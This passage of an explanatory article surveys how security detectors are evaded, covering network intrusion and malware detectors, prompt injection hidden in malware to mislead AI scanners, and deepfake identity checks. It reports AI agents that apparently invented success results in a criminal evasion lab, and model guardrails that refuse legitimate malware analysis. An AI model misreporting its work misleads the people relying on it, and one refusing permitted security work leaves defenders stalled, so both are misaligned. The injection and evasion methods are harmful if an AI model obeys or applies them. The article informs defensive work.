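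An outsider also can't see the detector's verdicts, because alerts go to the operator's staff. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe the detector as one of the best-protected parts of a network, and consider an attacker who can get into it to have already beaten the whole defence. elShehaby and Matrawy add that such an attacker would have little use for gradients, because they could try changes until one worked.

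Changes that evade the detector must also leave the attack working. For example, the receiving computer discards a packet whose header gives the wrong length. Changing the contents of an SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database, will probably break it.

Finally, operators retrain detectors as their networks change, so what an attacker learned about a model last week may no longer be true.

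elShehaby and Matrawy arrange these obstacles in an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it below. Some conditions are alternatives, and others must all hold at once. Their tree has two main branches. On one, the attacker changes the features directly, which requires access to them, knowledge of which ones can change and an up-to-date picture of the model. On the other, the attacker changes packets. Access is much easier there, but the packets must stay valid and harmful, and the attacker must deal with side effects and still faces most of the questions about features and model.

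An attack becomes less likely with each additional condition it must meet. An attacker who had to meet five independent conditions, each with an even chance, would meet all five about 3% of the time. Alternative routes make an attack more likely, because only one has to be open. The tree contains no probabilities, only marks for conditions that the researchers consider doubtful or partly feasible, so its conclusion depends on their judgement.

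### Three routes that might work

elShehaby and Matrawy find three routes partly practical, and see a catch in each.

The simplest evasion method is to change packets without any knowledge of the detector. In a 2024 experiment by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, infected machines inside an organisation did this by adding random padding to their packets. Almost any attacker could do the same, but the padding can make malicious traffic easier to detect, and an attacker without feedback won't find out.

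An attacker could also watch for indirect signs of how the detector reacts. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, sent slightly altered traffic and looked for shifts in response time, dropped packets, processor load and memory use. They then estimated which features had caused the shifts. elShehaby and Matrawy object that these signs also vary with network load, and that long probing may attract attention. A more basic problem is that an outsider can time a response but normally can't read the processor load or memory use of the machine that runs the detector.

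The last route is to train a substitute model. In 2023, Debicha and colleagues proposed that an attacker train one on traffic captured from infected machines, then adjust the duration, packet count and size of botnet traffic until it fools the substitute. But they assumed the attacker had half of the target's training data, which is a lot to collect by listening to a network.

### One day of retraining

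To test whether a changing model helps, elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of simulated network traffic. The detectors were a simple neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine, which classifies by a weighted sum, much like the toy detector. The researchers retrained each detector daily on a random sample of all the traffic up to that point, without adding adversarial examples.

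The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the first day's model and direct control of the features. They reasoned that if simple retraining weakened even this attacker, it should also help against a more realistic one. They calculated attacks from that model's gradients and tested them on it and on the models from the next two days. The table gives the results for projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps.

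| Detector | Measure | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Simple neural network | Malicious flows missed | 0% | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Convolutional network | Malicious flows missed | 0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
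| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Support vector machine | Malicious flows missed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

After one retraining, every detector was back above 90% accuracy, both against this attack and against the other two gradient methods the researchers tried. But accuracy is a poor measure of evasion here, because they altered harmless flows as well as malicious ones. Most of the convolutional network's errors on the first day were false alarms, which an intruder trying to stay hidden has no reason to cause. The simple neural network had missed no malicious flows before the attack, but after retraining it still missed more than one in ten, which would be enough for some intruders.

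The support vector machine's recovery is surprisingly complete. Adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on different data, and a retrained model shares some of its data with the previous version, so one would expect at least a few of the old attacks to still work.

The experiment used one dataset and covered three days, and the attacker never recalculated the attack. Someone who could get the model's gradients one day might well get them again the next. A 2022 study, cited in PostQuantum's *Adaptive Attacks Against ML Detection* (2026), also found wrong labels on 7.53% of the dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The retraining relied on labels that came with the dataset. On a live network somebody has to supply them, and if attacks that the detector missed are labelled harmless, retraining could teach it to keep missing them.

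elShehaby and Matrawy present the result cautiously, as an extra hurdle for attackers. They acknowledge that retraining probably does nothing against blind changes, which don't use gradients, and that an update can sometimes expose a model to an input it previously resisted.

### Which objections hold up?

The sceptics' objection to attacks that change features directly holds up well. Not knowing the features is less of an obstacle, because an attacker may not need to know them. NetMasquerade, which is missing from the sceptics' list of practical attacks, learned from the detector's verdicts alone. The Phantom State Attack used no feedback, though it failed on many kinds of traffic.

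The objection about queries fails against a detector that blocks traffic, because the attacker can tell from the missing reply that the traffic was blocked. An attacker may also be able to buy the same product and test it in private. That helps more against antivirus software, which runs much the same model on every customer's computer, than against a network detector trained on one customer's traffic.

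Some attacks are much harder to keep working than others. A flood can't slow down much and still work, whereas a malicious program can carry extra data that never runs. The evidence on changing models covers only attacks calculated from an old model's gradients. An attack that imitates ordinary traffic should go out of date only as fast as that traffic changes, but the retraining experiment didn't test one.

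The sceptics therefore have good reason to doubt that real attackers use gradient attacks on network detectors that only raise alerts, but less reason to doubt that attackers evade detectors in general.

### What attackers do instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked at what attackers had actually done. The idea came from a research seminar that July, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

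Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. Then they asked a security company for data from a detector in daily use, which applied deep learning to phishing websites (fake pages that steal passwords). In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks that still worked on a modern model. Leaving out a company's logo, for example, can defeat a detector that recognises brands by their logos.

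This shows that simple tricks cause trouble for a real detector, but it can't show that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contained pages close to the threshold. A careful attacker with a gradient would push a page well past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues did with their PDF files. The detector would confidently accept that page, so it would never have reached the experts. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more modest than their title.

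They also made an economic argument, which may be the better one. An attacker will choose the method that works with the least effort, and papers usually measure effort in queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and didn't need gradients. An attacker who values time over queries might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

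Attackers also usually have to get past more than the model. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers that mix learned models with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn from large numbers of queries. Few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom, and the final verdict is delayed, so a spammer has trouble telling which layer caught a message. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that for an intruder who already has access to a system, attacking the software around a model is often more practical than attacking its mathematics.

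The finding has held up so far. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has produced concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker could instead make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. Gradients mainly save the attacker time in finding changes worth trying.

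### Bypasses of real products

The best-documented bypass of a learned malware detector used no gradients either. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed it could get known malware past the antivirus product of BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance by adding text from a video game's program file to the end of the malware file. The added text never ran, so the malware worked as before. One password-stealing tool's score rose from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless).

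According to PostQuantum, Skylight tried this on 384 malicious files. The product missed 83.59% of them when the researchers added the text once, and 88.54% when they added it repeatedly. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives Skylight's success rate as about 85% in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Cylance's internal tests found a rate of 50%. Even at the lower figure, CERT/CC judged that an unsophisticated attacker could find a working bypass with little effort.

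Skylight's method is directly relevant to the query dispute because its researchers examined the product on their own machine and ran its scoring code as often as they liked. They noticed a mechanism that could override the model for certain families of programs, apparently to prevent false alarms. The game was one of these exceptions, and it led them to text that the model itself overvalued and that could be used to cause false negatives.

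Cylance issued a patch within three days. It added checks for tampering, limited how much some features could dominate the score and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) stressed that it was already on its sixth generation of models and could adapt quickly. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published text, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left room for similar tricks and that Skylight's way of finding the features would work on other companies' products. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports Skylight's view that the danger depended on how heavily a product relied on its model.

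MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that its maintainers still update, labels each case as an "exercise" or an "incident". The Cylance bypass is an exercise. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of an ATLAS record, describes another exercise, in which researchers built an imitation of the email security company Proofpoint's scoring model and used it to write malicious emails that the live system let through. In a third exercise, which PromptRiskDB also reproduces, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks got past a neural network that looks for the web addresses botnets generate.

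In one case in the catalogue, researchers used gradients on a substitute model to build malicious files, most of which then evaded the real antimalware model, according to PromptRiskDB. The technique can therefore work outside a purely academic setting, at least for researchers. *ATLAS* also lists an unknown malware author's attempt to mislead language models with text inside a file, a different kind of attack that the next section covers.

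*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a review of such cases, warns against treating them as evidence of crime. In some, academics attacked real systems without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to do the same. Those attacks show that a bypass was possible, but not how often criminals use one.

### A criminal test lab

A case from June 2026 comes closer to answering this question. The security company Sophos discovered a lab where a group was testing malware against endpoint detection and response products, which watch individual computers for signs of attack. Sophos linked the work to known ransomware and data theft. Its director of threat intelligence, Rafe Pilling, said the group was still active but declined to name it, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*.

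Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the attacker's lab. One virtual machine ran Sophos's product, another ran that of its competitor CrowdStrike, and a third had no such protection, for comparison. AI agents did much of the work inside Cursor, a programming tool. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set rules for the others, which read published security research, picked out techniques, tried them in the lab and reported the results. The attacker presented the work as a legitimate security test, probably to get around Claude's safeguards. People reviewed the results and steered the next round.

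The lab produced nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 evasion techniques. The agents at first reported that most failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that almost all got past the products.

That last claim is doubtful. Sophos found that the lab's recorded output didn't necessarily support it, and Sophos couldn't explain why. Pilling thought the agents had probably made up some of the results, as language models sometimes do. Sophos also doesn't report any of the modules evading its product on a victim's computer. Even a confirmed bypass wouldn't show which part of the product had failed, because these products combine learned models with fixed rules and other checks.

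The lab does show that criminals can query commercial security products in private, and that some think it worth the effort. They worked by guessing, as Apruzzese and colleagues described, but used AI agents to guess faster. They still risked being discovered. Sophos found the lab because an unfamiliar machine had appeared under a customer's account and Sophos's product raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder.

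### What the record leaves out

A successful evasion produces no alert, so security companies learn about it only if something else reveals it. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing emails that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months. They had these emails only because employees noticed and reported them, so the study doesn't include emails that fooled the employees too.

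Data from a security product have the same gap. PostQuantum describes an August 2026 analysis by Palo Alto Networks of 405 malware samples that used AI in some way. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers, and the company's products had blocked all of them. But the company took these counts from its own products' records, which might not include malware the products failed to recognise.

The gap may also make simple tricks look more dominant than they are. Suppose attackers carry out 900 successful evasions with simple tricks and 100 with gradients, and victims later discover 5% of the first group but only 1% of the second, which were made more carefully. The record would then contain 45 simple evasions and one gradient attack. Investigators might not recognise even that one, since they can rarely tell from a malicious file or a stream of packets how the attacker chose the changes.

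These numbers are invented, and the true ones could just as well be 1,000 and zero. But the simple tricks are known to work and take little effort, so most attackers have no reason to try anything harder. That may change if defenders get better at stopping the simple tricks.

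## How does malware mislead language models that inspect it?

Security teams now often ask a language model what a suspicious file does. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, cite two commercial examples, a tool from the malware-checking service VirusTotal that summarises code in plain English and the AI file analysis in Microsoft's Defender. Developers also use models to check packages, the ready-made code they download from public collections. A model can often recognise suspicious code even when the code's author has scrambled it, and can explain its verdict to an analyst. But the attacker wrote much of what the model reads, and can include text addressed to the model.

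### Why a model confuses data with instructions

A typical tool sends the model a prompt that explains the job, followed by the material to inspect. It can send a short script in full. A compiled program is usually too long, so software first extracts evidence such as readable text, the system functions the program can call and the product name in the file's details. The model then returns a verdict, often with a confidence score and an explanation.

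Prompt injection is possible because the model receives the prompt and the material as a single run of text and cannot reliably distinguish the two. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, compares it to SQL injection, in which a system also treats data as a command.

Prompt injection is easier for an attacker than most of the evasion described so far. Adding packets to network traffic changes several features at once and may spoil the attack. An injected prompt can go in a script's comments, which the computer skips, so the malware still works. The video game text that got malware past Cylance's product also left the malware working, but it fooled the model because the model had learned to associate certain features with harmless programs. A language model responds to the meaning of the text, so the attacker can just write a few sentences in English.

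### Claims and orders

The simplest method is to claim that the file is harmless. FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, includes a comment for AI systems that falsely describes the script as a piece of arithmetic. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, reports that the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts over 15 months, by at least four different attackers. Copying the comment took them no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it worked.

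Other malware authors instruct the model to report the file as clean. The security company Check Point published an early example in June 2025. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the attack failed against some of the models the researchers tested. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes the malware as incomplete and possibly a test run.

Choi and colleagues tested whether a false claim or a direct order, hidden in the same malware, would mislead a language model. They first showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 malicious Windows programs from a public collection. It rated 35 as malicious and gave the other 15 a milder verdict, so the researchers used only the 35. They then added text to a part of each file that never runs. An order to report the file as clean got none of the programs rated harmless, while a false but coherent description of the program as a legitimate product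 got 30 of them rated harmless.

The order probably failed because frontier models have become better at resisting instructions in untrusted text. The false account leaves the suspicious evidence visible and gives an innocent explanation for it, so there is no instruction for the model to resist.

The researchers also tried the false account on two other models and on 40 malicious Linux programs.

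| Model | Windows: rated harmless | Windows: rated anything milder than malicious | Linux: rated harmless | Linux: rated anything milder than malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The Linux programs resembled botnet malware for connected devices, and the innocent explanation fit their behaviour less well. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never rated a Windows program harmless, but they often rated one suspicious rather than malicious. That can help an attacker if analysts look first at files rated malicious. However, the researchers used Gemini's original verdicts as the baseline, so the other two models may have considered some of these programs only suspicious from the start.

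Gemini rated 15 of the 35 programs harmless when its prompt warned it to treat claims inside a file as unproven, down from 29 without the warning. (The first run without the warning had produced 30.) The attack still worked on more than 40% of the programs despite the warning.

The researchers used their own analysis tool, not VirusTotal's or Microsoft's. They left the executable code unchanged but didn't run the altered programs to confirm that they still worked. Windows Defender, Microsoft's commercial antivirus program, missed 10 of the 39 files it had detected before they were altered. Choi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the files' measurable features, which is the older kind of evasion, because Defender's ordinary scan doesn't interpret the story.

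### Stopping the analysis

An attacker may not need the model to judge malware harmless if they can stop it from reaching a verdict. Commercial models usually have guardrails, which are safety filters that block requests and answers on dangerous subjects. Some attackers now put text about such subjects into their malware, hoping that a guardrail will end the analysis.

In June 2026, attackers put text meant to mislead language models into packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python code. Zscaler, a security company, dates the first use to 8 June. The malware, called Hades, steals passwords and access keys from software developers' computers. According to the trade publication SC Media, the security company Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages, aimed at users of bioinformatics software, and then another 23 package versions. The malicious code began with a fake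 request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Endor Labs found that one file of more than 5 megabytes had this decoy text at the top and all the working code after it. The attackers also used a second method in the same campaign, as StepSecurity found an instruction to report the code as clean.

ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes a group with different aims using the same trick against a target in Ukraine. The attackers put a fake request for help with building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a script. The script was designed to install MATCHBOIL, a program that brings in further malware and is used only by UAC-0099, the Russia-aligned group to which ESET, a security company, attributes the attack. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy,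 and has passed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

Malware can also stop the analysis by giving the model too much text. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. ESET mentions a package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, whose author repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious part. If this filler uses up the context window, the tool may cut off the rest of the file, and the model may then judge the file without having received the malicious part.

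### Did any of it work?

The malicious files are good evidence of intent. ESET concludes that UAC-0099 was preparing for the possibility that the target's defences might include an AI system, much as it had checked for standard analysis programs in other attacks. But we can't tell from a comment in a script whether a model ever read it, or what happened if one did.

The same is true of the Hades packages. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the danger is limited to weak tools that feed the start of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. Socket's researchers, quoted by SC Media, stressed that ordinary detection methods still caught the malware.

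Cohen's team at the security company JFrog gave several AI models a malicious file from npm, part of a related wave of attacks. The file opened with text that resembled classified documents about weapons. Anthropic's Claude refused to analyse it in every setting the team tried. Google's Gemini chatbot detected the malware, but a guardrail blocked the answer when the team used the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the file to the end and reported both the malware and the injected text.

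The blocked models had judged the file correctly. As some of the answers appeared, the team saw the model identify the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced everything with a refusal. A model better at recognising malware would therefore not have helped.

The test covered only one file, and its results may already be out of date because companies often adjust their guardrails. It also used general-purpose models, not commercial malware scanners. A scanner built on one of these models would miss the file only if its developers had counted a refusal as a clean result and no other check caught it.

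Fetterman's study covers more malware, with 84 samples from four families, including FRUITSHELL. Cisco Talos collected the samples from January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The other techniques did worse, and the tests don't measure how often real attacks get past a scanner. Still, succeeding in about a third of runs is useful to an attacker who only has to add a few lines of text, especially one who sends the same file to many victims with different tools.

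How Cisco Talos searches for samples affects which tricks it finds. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that searches information about files, such as extracted text and antivirus labels, without downloading the files. One of its filters looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. This filter will find comments like the one in FRUITSHELL, but would probably miss a false product description like the one Choi and colleagues used, because it doesn't mention AI.

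Nobody has a good estimate of how common these tricks are. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, counted AI-related malware using records from customers' computers, but those records end in June 2025, a year before the Hades packages appeared.

### Readable text and missing verdicts

Fetterman argues that this kind of evasion is always detectable, because other tools can also read any text that the model can read. The security company Koi caught a malicious npm package this way, when an alert was triggered by a sentence its author had inserted to assure models that the code was legitimate. Without that sentence, the package might have attracted less attention.

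Readable text can still be hard to recognise as an attack. A false product description looks much like a true one, so a tool would have to check it against other evidence, such as a valid digital signature. Searching for suspicious phrases can also cause false alarms, because a harmless program that tests models for prompt injection may contain the same phrases. If few of the scanned files contain real attacks, these false alarms could outnumber the real finds.

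Refusals are easier to notice than false explanations, but only if the software around the model records them as refusals. Suppose a scanner receives 100 malicious packages with text meant to provoke a refusal, and the model refuses to analyse 40 of them. If the scanner treats a refusal as "nothing found", the model's guardrail causes 40 false negatives. A separate filter that recognises the text in 90% of the packages would reduce that to about four. The scanner could instead send every refusal to a person, which is one of the options Cohen recommends, but somebody would then have 40 more packages to check.

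A model's refusal to inspect a file delays the analysis even when nobody mistakes it for a clean verdict. Cisco Talos warned in its newsletter of 27 August 2026 that refusals can slow or halt an investigation while the attacker carries on. Asking the model to reason for longer doesn't reliably help. When Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, higher settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

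The newsletter argues that security teams should set their own guardrails and be able to lift particular ones when authorised. This would remove many unnecessary refusals, but a model provider has reason to hesitate because it can't easily tell a security team from an attacker posing as one. The operator of the lab that Sophos discovered posed as a security team.

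## How does a deepfake pass an automated identity check?

An impostor has to look or sound like a particular person, whereas malware only has to look harmless. The impostor usually also has to pass a test that this person is present. A deepfake provides the resemblance, but whether it also passes the test depends largely on how it reaches the system.

### From document to decision

When a customer opens a bank account from a phone, they usually start by photographing an identity document in the bank's app. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, reads the name and number, and may compare them with official records. The customer then takes a selfie or a short video. Telephone services use a voice sample instead. A liveness test checks whether the sample comes from a live person, and a matching model compares it with a reference, usually the photo on the document. The bank then accepts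 the customer, refuses them, or passes the case to staff.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, split this process into two tasks. Validation confirms that the document is genuine and its details are correct, while verification confirms that the applicant is its rightful owner. A stolen passport passes validation because it is a genuine document with correct details, so the bank depends on verification to stop the thief.

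### Faces and voices as distances

A face-matching model is a neural network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Its developers train it on many pictures of many people, so that two pictures of the same person get similar embeddings and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. The system then measures the distance between the selfie's embedding a and the document photo's embedding b, and accepts the match if the distance is below a threshold t:

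d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …) < t

Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a woman's document photo has the embedding (0.2, 0.9) and her selfie has (0.3, 0.8). The distance between them is 0.14, while a stranger's selfie at (0.9, 0.1) is 1.06 from the document photo. With a threshold of 0.6, the system accepts the woman and rejects the stranger. Voice matching works the same way, with embeddings that a model computes from recorded speech.

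A matcher's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. NIST allows a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100.

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ran a series of tests called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, 10 of the 16 systems that matched selfies to documents met all the department's minimum requirements, and five met its stricter goals.

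An impostor can improve the odds without a deepfake by choosing whom to impersonate, for example by searching a large pile of stolen documents for a good match. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher for pairs of demographically similar people than for random pairs. At that ratio, a system that accepts 1 in 10,000 random strangers would accept about 11 in 10,000 similar ones.

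The false match rate counts accidental resemblance, so even an excellent rate gives little protection against a forger who creates the resemblance on purpose.

### One face for two people

A face swap puts the victim's face on another person's head in a picture or video and keeps the other person's movements. A good swap has an embedding close to that of the victim's document photo.

A morph blends pictures of two people into one. In the example above, a morph of the woman and the stranger might have the embedding (0.55, 0.5), which is 0.53 from each of them. That is below the threshold of 0.6, so the picture matches both people. Real morphs needn't fall exactly halfway, because the check accepts any picture that is close enough to a person, even if it is closer to someone else. If a morph gets onto a genuine passport, two people can use it, and an inspection of the document finds no forgery.

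A Dutch criminal case shows that blended faces can get past a bank's identity check. The bank, ABN AMRO, let people open accounts with a photo of an identity document and a selfie. According to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), prosecutors told the Amsterdam district court that a man had passed this check with doctored images of his own face. He had taken some of the documents from social media, and others came from people who answered an advert for a flat and sent a copy when asked.

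The man told the court he knew nothing about deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had produced the images by controlling his computer remotely. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

The court convicted him in June 2026 and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for opening the bank accounts. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 47, one more than prosecutors had mentioned in March. He must also pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

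The bank discovered the fraud through an application that paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, by Brightside, a company that sells fraud training, says the automated check had accepted the pair and a human reviewer noticed the mismatch. That would fit how matching works, because two faces count as a match when the computed distance between them is below the threshold, even if anyone can see that they differ.

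It isn't clear which part of the check failed. Brightside says public reports don't establish whether the man uploaded his images or injected them into the data stream. It also calls the bank's test for a live person thin, but cites no technical evidence from the bank.

### Cloned voices and invented people

A cloned voice is synthetic speech that a model generates from recordings of a real person to imitate them. If the clone reproduces the features that the voice matcher measures, its embedding is close to the customer's. A telephone service has less information to check than a bank's app because it receives only sound, from a device it doesn't control. It may be unable to tell whether someone played the clone next to the phone or fed it straight into the call.

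Some impostors can generate the face of a person who doesn't exist, put it on a forged document and use the same face for the selfie. The two pictures match because they show the same invented person, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fraud.

The document check and a check against official records have to catch this kind of fraud. NIST requires services to confirm the applicant's details with the issuer of the document or another reliable source. An invented person's details shouldn't match the issuer's records unless the forger has used a real person's name and number.

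The document check itself is a weak point. NIST lets automated software accept up to one in ten forged documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones, and even these limits seem hard to meet. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested such software in 2025, and Biometric Update reported the results under the headline *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

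A service can also check whether the applicant's face matches any existing customer's. NIST permits this if no more than 1 search in 1,000 wrongly finds a match, and requires a person to review any match before the service turns the applicant away. Such a search might reveal someone using the same invented face under several names. It might also have linked some of the ABN AMRO accounts, though blending makes each picture less like the man's real face.

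### In front of the camera or behind it

Many liveness tests look for signs of a presentation attack, in which the camera films a fake. A phone screen can produce glare or a visible pixel pattern, a printed photo is flat, and a mask doesn't reflect light quite the way skin does.

An injection attack feeds a prepared video into the identity check in place of live camera footage. The attacker might use a virtual camera, which is software that a phone or computer treats as a camera. Because nobody films a screen, the video contains no screen glare. A liveness test can correctly find no screen, paper or mask in the picture and still accept a deepfake.

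Active liveness tests require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive tests only analyse the picture or video. A pre-recorded video may not match an unpredictable instruction, but a real-time face swap can follow it because a real person is making the movements.

Police in Jiaozhou, China, described an injection scheme in 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026), a group bought names, identity numbers and photographs for less than two dollars a person. It used AI to turn the photographs into videos of people blinking and moving their heads, then fed these to the identity checks of social media and video apps through virtual cameras. Police allege that the group registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts. That figure comes from a small outlet, but if it is roughly right, the scheme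 worked on a large scale.

In Spain, a suspect allegedly used a face swap during live video checks. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which can produce legally recognised signatures. He also used special lighting to imitate the security features of genuine documents. The swap briefly failed and the camera recorded his own face, which led to his arrest. SC Media doesn't say how many attempts succeeded.

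Better liveness tests may have encouraged injection. Kévin Carta, who directs the testing company CLR Labs, said in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best tests easily recognise a fake on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. NIST says liveness tests still offer some protection against injection, because the attacker must get the video into the data stream and also past the test, but that they aren't enough to stop every such attack.

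### What the standards demand

NIST's limits for remote checks cover matching, presentation attacks and documents, but not injection.

| What can go wrong | NIST's limit |
|---|---|
| The matcher accepts a different person | 1 in 10,000 comparisons |
| The matcher rejects the right person | 1 in 100 comparisons |
| The system accepts an impostor's presentation attack | Less than 7% of attacks |
| The software accepts a forged document | 10% of forged documents |
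| The software rejects a genuine document | 10% of genuine documents |
| The system accepts injected or forged media | No numerical limit |

The 7% limit applies to the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is how often the whole system accepts a fake used to impersonate someone. Tests must follow ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. Under this standard, testers calculate the rate separately for each type of fake, so a large number of easily caught printouts can't hide a weakness against masks.

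If a fake passes 7% of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 52% chance of being accepted at least once, assuming the tries are independent and the service never locks the attacker out. A low success rate per attempt is therefore much weaker protection than it seems if a service allows unlimited attempts.

NIST requires identity services to take specific precautions against injected and forged media but sets no maximum error rate, so a service could comply and still miss a large share of deepfakes. Services must look for signs of a virtual camera, a simulated phone or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. They must check everything an applicant submits for signs of manipulation, test that check on known forgeries, and, if an organisation that relies on the service asks, disclose how many it misses. In a live video session, staff must make random requests, such as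 asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only presentation attacks, not injection attacks, as ID Tech explains in *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. Europe addressed injection attacks first, with CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). This provisional specification from the European standards committee, CEN, gives laboratories a way to test whether a system detects injected samples. CEN approved it for three years and planned to ask its members after two whether it should become a full European standard.

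The Swedish standards catalogue now lists CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), which may be a new edition or just the Swedish adoption of the 2024 text. The CEN standard does not cover presentation attacks, which fall under the ISO standard, so a buyer who wants evidence on both kinds of attack needs both tests. An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, reached its first working draft in April 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025).

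The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services in the United States against NIST's guidelines, has added injection attack detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

### How well liveness tests work

The DHS rally also tested six active and 12 passive liveness systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports two error rates, the share of presentation attacks that the liveness test classifies as genuine and the share of genuine users it classifies as attacks. Unlike NIST's 7% limit, the first rate does not account for the face matcher, which might still reject the fake.

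| Requirement | Active systems that met it | Passive systems that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Few attacks accepted | 3 of 6 | 1 of 12 |
| Few genuine users rejected | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |

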